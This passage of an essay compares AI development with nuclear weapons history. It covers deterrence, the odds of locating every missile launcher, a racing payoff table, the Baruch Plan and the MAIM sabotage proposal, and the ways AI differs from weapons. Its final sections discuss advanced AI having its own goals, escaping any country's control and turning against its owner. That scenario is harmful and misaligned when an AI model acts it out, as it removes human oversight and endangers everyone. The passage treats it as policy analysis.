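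In the 2014 discussion, Christiano calculated that even if a project with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to steal everyone else's. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world.

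Nuclear weapons also limit what a lead in AI can achieve. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it stopped other nuclear powers from credibly threatening retaliation. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia to give way on anything Russia cares about enough. To remove that limit, an attacker would have to find almost every missile launcher and submarine at once. If it finds each of n targets with probability p, independently of the others, then

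chance of finding them all = p^n

A strike's chance of succeeding against all 100 targets is 0.6% if its chance against each one is 95%, 37% if it is 99% and 90% if it is 99.9%. These figures assume that failures are independent, which real ones wouldn't be, since one good decoy might fool every sensor. But they show how steady progress in detection could undermine deterrence quite suddenly, much as cannon brought down castle walls.

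Lalwani and Winter-Levy think this is unlikely. A defender can counter better sensors with netting, decoys and faster vehicles, and the attacker can't test its system beforehand. A single missed submarine could carry up to 200 warheads. They think the most dangerous case is one in which AI improves faster than other countries can adapt, which is more likely in a fast takeoff.

Whether countries should race at all depends partly on how valuable they believe a lead would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with payoffs to one country, where higher numbers are better.

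| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races, on the advocates' view | 4 | 2 |
| Country races, on the critics' view | 3 | 1 |

The advocates think racing is better whether or not the rival races. The critics assign racing a lower payoff in both cases, because they doubt that the winner could dominate and think a mutual race would be very dangerous.

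This isn't quite enough to support their conclusion. On the critics' numbers, racing is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Holding back is better only if racing makes the rival more likely to race. If the rival races with probability a when the country holds back and b when the country races, holding back is worth 3 − 3a and racing is worth 3 − 2b, so holding back is better only if b is more than 1.5 times a. For example, if the rival has a 40% chance of racing anyway, the country's decision to race would have to raise that chance above 60%.

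The authors warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but they argue that racing provokes rivals, and the history of the bomb gives this some support. Ord reports that the Soviet Union expanded its programme in 1942, the year its spies learned that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb. *Are you really in a race?* adds that the Americans were racing against Germany, which had already decided not to pursue a bomb project on a comparable scale.

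### Policies modelled on nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

Critics often say AI and nuclear technology are too different for such lessons. Hatz answers that, even without close similarity, the comparison supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps identify policies that are likely to fail, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss seriously.

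In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States made the radical proposal that an international body should control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Some researchers have since proposed similar international control of AI. People who expect a sudden takeoff have a particular reason to want it, since the rules would have to be in force before anyone pulled far ahead.

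The main criticism is that such a plan can look like a way for the leader to keep its lead. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for this reason, and that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) quotes a study by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who found that support for radical control schemes can be broad but also "tenuous and cynical".

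This suggests that countries should negotiate while nobody knows who will win, which is easier in a gradual takeoff. But a gradual takeoff also makes the danger look less urgent, and serious attempts at international control of the bomb began only after Hiroshima.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) borrow from deterrence instead. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would start with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and could go as far as bombing data centres. Governments that expect this response have little reason to seek dominance through AI.

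The main criticism is that governments may not see a dangerous project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that cost comparatively little to develop. A fast takeoff would worsen the problem by leaving governments less time to react.

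Uncertainty could also lead to needless attacks. Suppose a government thinks being dominated would be ten times as bad as the conflict its attack would start. It will then attack whenever it sees more than a 10% chance that its rival is about to succeed, and when the chance is just over 10%, almost nine in ten such attacks would be needless.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the proposal doesn't set clear limits that governments could monitor. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage could delay dangerous AI but not prevent it permanently, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary.

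Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would passively watch a rival turn its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, and that the right measures could make the result more stable. That is a good argument for clearer communication between rivals, but it doesn't show that deterrence would hold. MAIM also requires a takeoff fast enough for a lead to be decisive, but slow enough for rivals to notice and respond.

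Hatz is probably right that the nuclear comparison can be useful for policy despite the differences, but her defence doesn't extend to forecasts of takeoff. Policymakers can learn from a failed treaty even if AI is nothing like uranium. The bomb's jump in destructive power, however, is evidence for a similar jump in AI only if AI shares whatever caused it. The third use also has a drawback, because a famous precedent can lend respectability to bad ideas as well as good ones. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI.

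### How AI differs from a weapon

People still use the nuclear comparison. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) treats nuclear arms control as a template for military AI. It notes that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. It also lists three ways AI differs from nuclear weapons: companies lead its development, it is digital, and it changes too fast for slow negotiations. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) had already argued that the differences matter more than the similarities.

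Some of these differences make earlier weapons a poorer guide to how abruptly AI will improve, and others make nuclear policy a poorer guide to AI policy.

**AI is a general-purpose technology**, which weakens both arguments. Unlike an unfinished bomb, AI is useful long before it reaches AGI. A government also can't restrict AI the way it restricts warheads without affecting hospitals, schools and most businesses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies as evidence that rapid military dominance is unlikely, because armies still need large numbers of weapons and factories take time to build them.

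**AI is easier to copy than nuclear weapons.** A Soviet spy with a full description of the plutonium bomb still needed plutonium to build one, whereas a thief who steals a trained model's parameters has a working system and needs only chips to run it. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, therefore expects AI to spread much more easily than nuclear weapons once developers release models or their methods become known. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate the leading companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five would keep out the most capable states.

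AI models are easy to copy, which weakens policies modeled on efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Easy copying doesn't make a jump in AI capabilities any less likely, and it could make the effects of a jump more sudden, because a company could put a new model on all its chips almost immediately, whereas the United States had to build its bombs one at a time.

Companies build AI and release partial versions to earn income, which makes the bomb a poorer guide to AI takeoff. Private development weakens the policy comparison less, because governments can regulate companies or take over their projects. If a government took over and worked in secret, AI development would be more like the Manhattan Project, and the public would be more likely to see a sudden leap in capabilities.

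**AI is hard to detect.** This mainly weakens the policy argument. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. No instrument can do the same for a dangerous AI model. One study in Hatz's review argues that inspectors could cope by concentrating on chips, which are physical objects from a few suppliers. But that depends on dangerous AI needing a lot of chips. If Byrnes is right that a single gaming chip could train a human-level system, controls on large data centres would miss it.

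**AI may act on its own.** Guns and bombs have no goals, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that advanced AI systems probably will have them. A country that tries to dominate the world with these systems may therefore be following a fundamentally flawed strategy, according to the paper. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that a very fast intelligence explosion might put an AI far ahead of everybody while leaving no country in control of it.

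The possibility that AI could turn against its owner has little bearing on whether AI will improve suddenly, but it greatly weakens the case for policies that treat AI as a weapon its owner can rely on. The local peoples who fought alongside Cortés are a closer parallel, since they used a powerful ally to defeat their enemies and then lost their independence to it. The risk of losing control of AI also gives rivals a reason to cooperate that they didn't have in 1946, when the Soviet Union had to fear American bombs but the United States didn't have to fear that its own bombs would turn against it.
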